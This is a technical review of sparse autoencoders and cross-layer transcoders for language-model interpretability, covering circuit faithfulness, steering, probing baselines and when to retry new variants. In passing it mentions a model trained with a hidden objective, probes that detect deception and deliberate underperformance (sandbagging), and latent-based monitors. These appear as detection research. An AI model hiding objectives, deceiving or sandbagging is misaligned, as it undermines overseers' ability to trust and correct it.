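Consider a small graph with invented numbers for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". A Copenhagen latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Denmark latent, so it contributes 2. An error term contributes another 0.5, which gives the Denmark latent a pre-activation of 2.5. If this exceeds the threshold, the latent activates and raises the score of the output "Denmark". One path in the graph is therefore:

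"Copenhagen" token → Copenhagen latent → Denmark latent → output "Denmark"

The Copenhagen latent supplies 80% of the Denmark latent's input, and the error term supplies the rest. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the error term's share cannot be traced further back. Suppose the Copenhagen latent gets 90% of its input from the token and 10% from another error term, and the output depends only on the Denmark latent. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes, and would be 0.90 here.

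The replacement score tends to fall as paths get longer, because errors can enter at every step. With 10% error at each step, a path with two steps keeps 81% of the influence, but a path with seven keeps 48%. A method can raise its score by reconstructing each layer better or by using fewer steps, but using fewer steps is an improvement only if the model itself uses fewer steps.

### How closely CLTs match the model

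Ameisen and colleagues tested CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced its MLPs without error corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average text, because the team kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. CLTs did better on this test than per-layer transcoders.

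The largest CLTs also failed to reconstruct a noticeable part of the MLP outputs. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model at an L0 of 88, and 21.7% for Haiku at an L0 of 235. Haiku is the larger model, and its error was higher even though its CLT had a larger dictionary and more active latents.

CLT graphs have shorter paths than per-layer transcoder graphs and trace more of the prompt's influence on the output. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. The completeness score, which measures how much of each node's input is accounted for, was only slightly higher for the CLT, at 0.80 compared with 0.78. Much of the CLT's lead in the replacement score may therefore come from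 having fewer steps.

The scores also depend on how a CLT enforces sparsity. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares giving every layer the same number of active latents with fixing only the total and letting the number vary by layer. With 360 active latents under both rules, fixing only the total raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Draye and colleagues report scores of about 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although scores from different models and prompts are not directly comparable.

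A more important test is whether the graph predicts what happens when someone changes the model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents and compared the effects with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 for pairs of latents, so the graph was a useful guide. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects.

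The error terms may contribute to this because they stay fixed at their values from the unchanged prompt. In the earlier example, the correction would stay at 3 after an intervention even if the CLT's real error had become 5. The graphs also leave out how the model computed its attention patterns, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why.

### Shortcuts that the model does not take

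The sharing that shortens CLT graphs can also make them wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer's single neuron combines the results.

The study trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders captured both steps, but the CLT had no active latents in the second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The CLT's graph would therefore suggest that the answer does not depend on any intermediate result, but removing the network's own second-layer neuron breaks the network.

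The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose one latent writes a vector of length one to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents, each writing one such vector, have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty lowers the shared latent's penalty further, and under a TopK rule it counts as one active latent instead of four. Once a latent is active in an early layer, writing to later layers therefore adds little to the penalty and nothing to the TopK count.

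Two results from language models fit this explanation. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the output in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers.

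The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also activated on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no equivalent in the CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

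This example doesn't prove that the CLT was wrong, because nobody knows the model's true circuit and the two sets of transcoders came from different teams. The hand-built network gives clearer evidence, but it is tiny, and a lookup table is much less practical when there are more than 16 possible inputs. The study acknowledges both limits and suggests penalising the decoder vector for each layer separately, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed.

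Ameisen and colleagues had described a similar risk. On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT combined into latents at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but omits a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce one another. If the original model works that way too, the CLT has left out part of the mechanism.

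Per-layer transcoders do not remove the problem entirely. Researchers at Anthropic show in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the original model's, even for absolute values, which two ReLU neurons per number can compute exactly. Repeated training data can lead to this. If one list of ten numbers appears very often, a single latent that activates on the list and outputs all ten answers is sparser than ten latents that each compute one.

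### Planning rhymes with open CLTs

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used CLTs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that latents for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Injecting such a latent made the second line end with the chosen word in 70% of 25 poems. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

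Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, tested whether this extends to public CLTs on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He suppressed latents for the expected rhyme and added a latent for another word, at one position in the prompt at a time. He tried eight strengths and measured the probability that the model would produce the new word next. The best results for the seven combinations were:

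| Model | CLT | Rhyme group | Increase over baseline | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 latents | -out | 9,974,880 times | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 latents | -ee | 806,260 times | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 33,860 times | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 157 times | 0.0000045 |
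| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 16.4 times | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 5.4 times | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 3.8 times | 0.0000008 |

The measured effect of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude across CLTs tested with the same protocol. Someone who tested only the last CLT might have concluded that steering with CLTs fails, even though the first CLT's result suggests that it works very well. A result from one CLT is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

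Jacopin attributes the differences to the CLTs and not to the language models, but the table cannot fully separate the two because the two mntss CLTs are for Gemma and Llama, while all the BlueLightAI ones are for Qwen. The fairest comparison is on Qwen3-0.6B with the "-ation" rhyme, where two CLTs from the same maker gave increases of 33,860 times and 5.4 times. Even there, the choice of latent mattered at least as much as the choice of CLT. In the CLT with the larger effect, injecting a general latent for the rhyme group instead of one for the specific word cut the increase from 33,860 times to 3.5 times.

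The ratios also make the practical effect look larger than it is. An increase of 33,860 times still left the new word with a probability below 1%, and the best of the random latents and directions Jacopin tried reached about a quarter of that. Only the Gemma and Llama combinations at the top of the table had effects large enough to change the text the model would normally produce.

None of the cross-layer transcoders reproduced the evidence for planning. In six of the seven combinations, steering worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and in the seventh it worked best one token earlier. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. When Gemma had to write a whole line, injecting "around" at the line break put that word first in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match.

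A weak CLT could have caused this negative result, so Jacopin ran another test on Gemma that didn't use a CLT. He replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which is not a statistically significant difference. This makes it less likely that the CLT caused the negative result, at least for Gemma.

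These models are far smaller than Haiku, and planning may develop only in larger ones. Jacopin notes that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found stronger planning in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. That study used per-layer transcoders, so its result does not directly support CLTs either.

### Tests against simpler methods

The comparisons with SAEs do not show whether transcoders would pass the tests that SAEs failed. Paulo and colleagues did not include a linear probe on the full activation vector in their probing comparison. They also could not use the SAEBench tests for unlearning and removing concepts, because those tests assume that the latents hold all the information in the residual stream.

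Ameisen and colleagues did compare transcoders with a baseline that was not a sparse dictionary, the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. Both CLTs and per-layer transcoders gave a much better trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But this shows only that transcoders are useful for describing a computation, not that they help detect or change behaviour.

Jacopin repeated a steering experiment that used the difference between average activations on two sets of poems. On Llama 3.2 3B, this cut the rate of rhyming from 60% to 30%. He did not compare the method with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the same measure, and it changed how often the model rhymed without controlling which word it chose. On Llama 3.2 1B, he compared per-layer transcoders with CLTs, and both could make a chosen word very likely. The CLT at first appeared to have no effect because the rule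 for ranking latents had picked the wrong ones.

None of these studies compares transcoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests, with prompting for steering, or with finetuning for unlearning. The earlier negative results don't settle how transcoders would perform, because transcoders have a different training target. But there is little reason to expect a large gain in detection, because a sparse probe on transcoder latents would still be limited to a few latents.

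## When does a refined variant deserve a fresh trial?

Researchers can change an SAE's design much faster than anyone can retest each version on the tasks that earlier ones failed. Every trial uses time and computing power that could go to other methods. But refusing all new trials could mean rejecting a good method because of a fault that someone has already fixed. Even the critics did not rule out new trials, and DeepMind later released SAEs that address several of the suspected faults.

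### How far the critics went

Smith and colleagues did not expect SAEs, transcoders or crosscoders (sparse dictionaries trained on several layers or models at once) to transform interpretability soon, and thought it plausible that they never would. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. No single negative result had persuaded them, because it is not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs best, but the shortage of successes worried them more. The few clear wins over baselines mostly came from rather contrived settings with simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They argued that better examples should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

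The team also called Matryoshka SAEs a hopeful sign, because a fairly small change to the loss had made substantial progress on absorption and composition. It could imagine returning to SAE research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. It advised others to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given L0, and instead to work out why a known fault happens, change the design accordingly and check that the fault has shrunk.

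Kantamneni and colleagues were similarly careful, writing that their results on 113 classification tasks could not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their post about the paper, presents it as a single rigorous data point. They thought it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious kind of SAE, as long as nobody treats that hope as evidence that current SAEs work well. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports hearing from people that SAEs don't work and calls this an overcorrection.

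In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. Detecting harmful requests, steering towards a named concept and unlearning biology knowledge all start from a known concept. If they are right, another failure on those tasks would be weak evidence about how well SAEs work for discovery.

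### What a strong baseline counts against

A discussion copied under DeepMind's post considered whether the linear probe's success counts against SAEs or against interpretability in general. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, defended SAEs as a form of unsupervised learning, which he called the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that people had hoped SAEs would lead to unexpected discoveries but also represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose activations completely. He thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better at probing.

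Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He expected that even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If they don't, improving the SAE won't produce the advantage DeepMind was looking for.

Nanda answered that his conclusion also rested on the other failed tasks and on faults such as absorption. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that did slightly worse than the linear probe. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

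Marks then distinguished faults such as poor reconstruction, which count against SAEs specifically, from strong simple baselines, which can count against interpretability as a whole. His example was an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. SAEs seemed useful until searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Such a baseline makes the SAE's success less impressive and suggests that fewer tasks need interpretability. Marks doesn't count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. A better SAE could therefore match the probe without giving anyone a reason to use the SAE.

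Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote DeepMind's post, had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought that SAEs had done poorly for the amount of work put into them. He found the new research on CLTs exciting, but saw many uncertainties about whether it would lead to a real benefit for safety.

Marks suggested a probing test he would consider fair. A person would read the latents' descriptions and choose which latents a probe may use, so the test would measure the benefit of understanding them. A later commenter, apparently also Marks, wrote that most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody has data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. In the earlier example of professors and nurses, someone who knows that gender is a misleading cue can delete gender latents from the classifier without any labelled examples of gender. The commenter conceded that deleting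 gendered words also works well here. Another commenter doubted that cases without such data would be common in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the data.

### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of sparse dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes JumpReLU SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of every model, and crosscoders trained on four layers of each model. It includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which take a lot of compute to train, for only the two smallest models.

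Several of the changes address faults that researchers had suspected in earlier SAEs:

| Suspected fault | Change in Gemma Scope 2 | Result in the technical paper's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Matryoshka training | No absorption scores |
| Very frequent latents | A penalty on frequent latents | None active on more than 10% of tokens |
| No model-written replies in the chat SAEs' training text | Finetuning on replies by the chat models | No detection test |
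| Latents spent on the linear part of an MLP | A direct linear path in transcoders and CLTs | Better reconstruction at a given L0 |
| One feature spread over several layers | Crosscoders and CLTs | Fewer latents needed to explain an output, in an example prompt |

The sparsity penalty is new too. Instead of charging a fixed amount for each active latent, it pushes the number of active latents towards a target T:

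λ · (2/T) · (‖h‖₀ − T)²

If the target is 50 active latents, the penalty is 4λ for 60 and 100λ for 100. The penalty lets researchers choose L0 in advance, as with TopK, while keeping JumpReLU's learned thresholds.

Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) credits Matryoshka training with helping SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixing certain flaws in the first collection. The technical paper supports only part of this, because it evaluates the SAEs mainly on proxy metrics such as reconstruction, latent frequency and automated interpretability. Removing very frequent latents is also not clearly an improvement. Smith and colleagues had warned that their frequency penalty might just split an unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. Some very frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody has learned to interpret.

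McDougall and colleagues do not claim to have reversed the negative results. They say they are less excited about research into new SAE architectures than about circuit analysis and practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour. They list finding tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines as an open problem.

### Recent tests and uses

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the March 2025 test on Gemma Scope 2. In the closest experiment, Mallagundla and Patel (2026, *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*) trained small networks to label the topic of every token in a conversation. They used 10,000 synthetic conversations and seven topics, such as legal, financial and healthcare. The networks received either 150 selected latents from each of ten layers or the full activation vectors from the same layers.

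On the 4-billion-parameter model, with latents chosen for how strongly they separate the topics, the results were:

| Network | Macro-F1: latents | Macro-F1: raw activations | Parameters: latents | Parameters: latents plus encoder | Parameters: raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
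| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged equally over the topics. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE is not necessary for accuracy but makes the monitor smaller. This reduction is less once we count the 3.84 million encoder weights that compute the selected latents. They also did not try to shrink the raw activations, for example by keeping 150 principal components from each layer, so their experiment doesn't show that a small monitor needs an SAE. It does show that someone can inspect a named latent in the monitor's input without losing much accuracy.

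The evidence from practical use is mixed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* carries a February 2026 notice that the company had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Mallagundla and Patel report that in September 2026 Goodfire's practical guide advised against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. But they also cite an October 2025 case in which SAE probes succeeded with a known concept. The probes detected personal data in production at the Japanese company Rakuten, and they transferred from synthetic training data to real traffic better than other probing methods did. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents sparse features as tools for developing language models.

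### Four conditions for a new trial

Smith and colleagues' advice to fix known faults suggests three conditions for a new trial: researchers should know why the earlier variant failed, the new variant should address that cause, and a quick diagnostic should show that the fault has shrunk. The discussion of baselines suggests that the task should also leave enough room to beat the baseline.

Researchers can often find the cause without training a new SAE. Suppose a sparse probe misses requests about poison. Researchers can look for a more specific poison latent that is active on those requests and contributes to the general "harmful" direction. If they find one, absorption is a plausible cause, and a Matryoshka SAE might help. If a linear probe on the full reconstruction misses the same requests, the SAE has probably lost the information. Matryoshka training would then be a poor fix, because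 it tends to make reconstruction slightly worse.

Some changes act on the measured failure directly. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, finetune an existing SAE with the loss

loss = reconstruction error + λ‖h‖₀ + β · classification error

The last term comes from a probe that uses the latents to predict a label, such as whether a text is toxic. This pushes the SAE towards latents that make good sparse probes, which directly addresses the gap between sparse and linear probes. But it uses labels, which ordinary SAE training does not. A fair comparison would give the linear probe the same labels, and success on toxicity would not show that the SAE had become better at finding properties without labels.

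A diagnostic is useful because it takes less work than a full trial, but passing it only justifies further testing. Matryoshka SAEs clearly passed the absorption test, yet their advantage on the 113 classification tasks almost disappeared in a later retest.

The last condition rules out repeating the test on harmful requests, where a probe already scored 0.999. Detecting deception in unfamiliar settings leaves far more room for improvement. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They then tried to improve the probes by restricting them to a few of the top 100 principal components of the activations.

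To choose the components, a language model read the examples at both ends of each one, described the contrast, and rated how well it should transfer. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in both of two runs. They also made a selection using labels from the test domain, which shows roughly how much a better choice could achieve. The AUROC scores on the two harder datasets were:

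| Test data | Linear probe on all activations | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by description closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading data and 25% on sandbagging. The experiment covers only one model and one training dataset, but it resembles the test that Marks considered fair, with principal components in place of latents. An SAE probe would now have to beat 0.881 on the insider trading data to show that its latents are better building blocks than principal components, which need no dictionary training. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already found that linear probes detect deception better than SAE probes.

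Applied to three of the variants, the conditions give different answers:

| Variant | Does it act on a known cause? | Does a diagnostic show the change? | Is a new trial worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Yes, on shrinkage, but shrinkage did not cause the main failures | Yes, better reconstruction at a given L0 | No, unless another change comes with it |
| Matryoshka | Yes, where absorption caused the missed cases | Yes, much lower absorption | Yes, on a task with room to win, after checking the missed cases |
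| CLT | Yes, on features repeated across layers, which matters for tracing circuits | Partly, because shorter graphs can also come from shortcuts | Yes for circuit tracing, but not for detection |

Most of the negative results came from JumpReLU SAEs, so a new threshold or a slightly better reconstruction score is a poor reason to repeat those tests. There is a better case for testing Gemma Scope 2, which combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, a frequency penalty and training data that includes replies from the chat models. Its SAEs are also public, so a new trial would mostly require training probes. If the trial succeeded, researchers would still need to remove the changes one at a time to find out which had helped.

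CLTs should be tested on a task that involves tracing a computation. For example, researchers could use a CLT's graph to predict how an intervention will change the original model's answer, then compare those predictions with ones from per-layer transcoders. They should also compare the graph with hypotheses that people form just by testing prompts, because this simpler method might explain the behaviour equally well. The trial should include several public CLTs because their steering results have varied so much.

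### How much do repeated failures prove?

An invented example shows how failures should affect the decision. Suppose only two explanations are possible, each with a starting probability of 50%. If SAEs share a fundamental fault, every variant will fail. If the faults are specific to variants, each variant fails with probability 0.6, independently of the others. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives

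P(shared fault) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.6ⁿ)

If there is no shared fault, the probability that three variants all fail is 0.6³, or 0.216, so three failures raise the probability of a shared fault from 50% to 82%. The next variant can succeed only if there is no shared fault, and then with probability 0.4, so its chance of success is 0.18 × 0.4, or about 7%.

If a trial costs C and a success would be worth V, the trial is worth running when the chance of success times V exceeds C. The last column gives the smallest ratio of V to C that would justify another trial:

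| Independent failures so far | Probability of a shared fault | Chance that the next variant succeeds | Value needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5 |
| 1 | 63% | 15% | 7 |
| 2 | 74% | 11% | 9 |
| 3 | 82% | 7% | 14 |
| 6 | 96% | 2% | 56 |

These figures assume that variants fail independently, which is rarely true in practice. Two SAEs may share an encoder, training text and a target L0, so one correctable mistake could make both fail. In the extreme case, three variants always succeed or fail together, so their three failures count as one and the probability of a shared fault is only 63%.

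As an intermediate case, suppose that if faults are specific to variants, a close relative of a failed variant fails with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. Three related variants would then all fail with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384. After three such failures, the probability of a fault shared by all SAEs is about 72%, slightly less than after two independent failures. Another close relative would have a 6% chance of success, compared with 11% for a variant without the same weaknesses. A design that replaces the encoder may therefore deserve a trial more than one that only changes the activation function.

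Four of the five main studies reporting failures relied mostly on Gemma Scope, so their results are much weaker evidence that all SAEs share a fault than four independent failures would be. They are better evidence that Gemma Scope's SAEs are a poor choice for several tasks.

Passing a quick diagnostic can justify a full trial that otherwise wouldn't be worthwhile. Suppose every variant that would succeed passes the diagnostic, and 30% of those that would fail also pass. After three independent failures, a variant that passes has a 20% chance of success instead of 7%. The full trial is worthwhile if success would be worth at least about five times the effort of running it, instead of fourteen times.

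The example also shows why a task needs room for improvement. If success means beating the baseline by a clear margin and the baseline is almost perfect, every variant will fail under either explanation, so further failures would not change the probability of a shared fault.

### What would a fair trial look like?

Researchers could run a version of Yoo and Skapars' deception test on Gemma 3, using the SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. The main comparison would be among a linear probe on all activations, principal components chosen by their descriptions, and SAE latents chosen the same way. If the latents only matched the principal components, any improvement would have come from choosing by description, not from the SAE.

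Researchers should give every method the same labelled examples and the same number of tuning attempts. They should also use validation data to choose the layer and the way of combining tokens separately for each method. Using one layer for all of them could favour the linear probe, which can add up many weak signals in a layer where no small group of latents captures the property. The baselines need as much work as the SAEs. In their post, Kantamneni and colleagues say that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

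The trial should include several SAEs with different random seeds and L0 values. Gemma Scope 2 only partly allows this. Its target L0 values range from 10 to 150, and it provides extra seeds for just one combination of dictionary size and L0 at the selected layers. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of damaged latents below an L0 of about 200. The right value for Gemma 3 may differ, but a failure at 50 or 100 would not rule out success at a higher L0. The trial should also run the same test on partly random dictionaries, to show whether the trained directions contribute anything.

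Researchers should fix the criterion for success before they see any test scores. They could require the SAE probe to beat the best baseline by 0.02 AUROC, averaged over all test datasets, with at least four of five seeds. Or they might accept a slightly lower score if the probe used only ten latents that people could inspect. That would fit Smith and colleagues' willingness to count a near match as a success if the method was different enough. But if researchers decided only after the trial that a near match was good enough, almost any result would look like a success.

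When a variant is unlikely to work, a pass is more likely to be luck. After three independent failures, the variant has a 7% chance of working. If a useless variant passes the trial by luck 5% of the time and a good one always passes, a pass would be genuine only about 60% of the time. If researchers test five useless versions and report the best, at least one will pass by luck about 23% of the time, and a reported success would then be genuine only about one time in four. Any variant that passes is therefore worth testing again on new data.

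The choice of label matters too. A commenter under Smith and colleagues' post pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An SAE could represent the model's concept well and still score worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. A linear probe could also be trained on those refusals, so it would still be a necessary baseline.

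### Could new variants postpone a verdict forever?

If each failure counts only against the variant that failed, we will never reach a conclusion, because supporters can always propose another variant with a different encoder, penalty or training set. Smith and colleagues themselves found it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

Most practical decisions can be made without judging every possible SAE. Someone who needs to detect harmful requests today can use a linear probe, and can switch if an SAE later does better in a fair trial. Whoever proposes a new variant has the burden of proof. They should identify the fault it fixes and say in advance which result would convince them that this fault doesn't explain the earlier negative results.

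Supporters might also say that most variants of any new method fail, so three failures prove little. That assumption weakens the evidence against the general idea, but it also makes each new trial harder to justify. In the invented example, suppose each variant fails with probability 0.9 even when there is no shared fault. Three independent failures then raise the probability of a shared fault only from 50% to 58%, but the next variant's chance of success is just 4%, lower than the 7% in the original example.
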